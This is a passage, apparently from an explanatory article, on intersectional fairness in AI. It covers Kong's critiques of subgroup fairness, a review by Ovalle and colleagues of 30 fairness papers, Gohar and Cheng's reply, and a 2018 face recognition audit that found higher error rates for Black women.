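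Kong also sees a dilemma in the choice of subgroups. Researchers can keep adding attributes until each group is a single person, or they can stop at groups large enough for reliable statistics and leave out people who rarely appear in the data. Some groups have no label. When the operator of an airport scanner has to choose between "male" and "female", auditors can't use the scanner's records to calculate a false alarm rate for Black nonbinary travellers.

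The third objection is that equal rates can preserve an unfair situation. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which Black people earn a small share of the doctorates. An algorithm that admits a third of each group will choose 10 white men and 1 Black woman. Kong argues that a fair algorithm may have to admit 2 or all 3 of the Black women. Whether that is right depends on whether admissions should make up for past exclusion, which no fairness measure can determine.

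In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that most reduced intersectionality to fairness between subgroups. Only 53% of the papers discussed power. The share was 64% among papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality and 25% among those that did not, though the second group had only eight papers. Ovalle and colleagues also criticise papers that describe power as something an AI system has, because this draws attention away from the people who choose the system's data and goals.

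Even in their critiques, Kong calls debiasing for subgroups a step forward, and Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness outright. Gohar and Cheng accept several of Kong's points, including the one about small groups, but reply that researchers have to measure biases against subgroups to reduce them. Kong's main example supports this reply. A 2018 audit of three commercial face recognition systems found error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women and below 1% for white men. Researchers might have expected such a gap from the history of racism and sexism, but they needed separate error rates for each subgroup to learn how large it was in each product.
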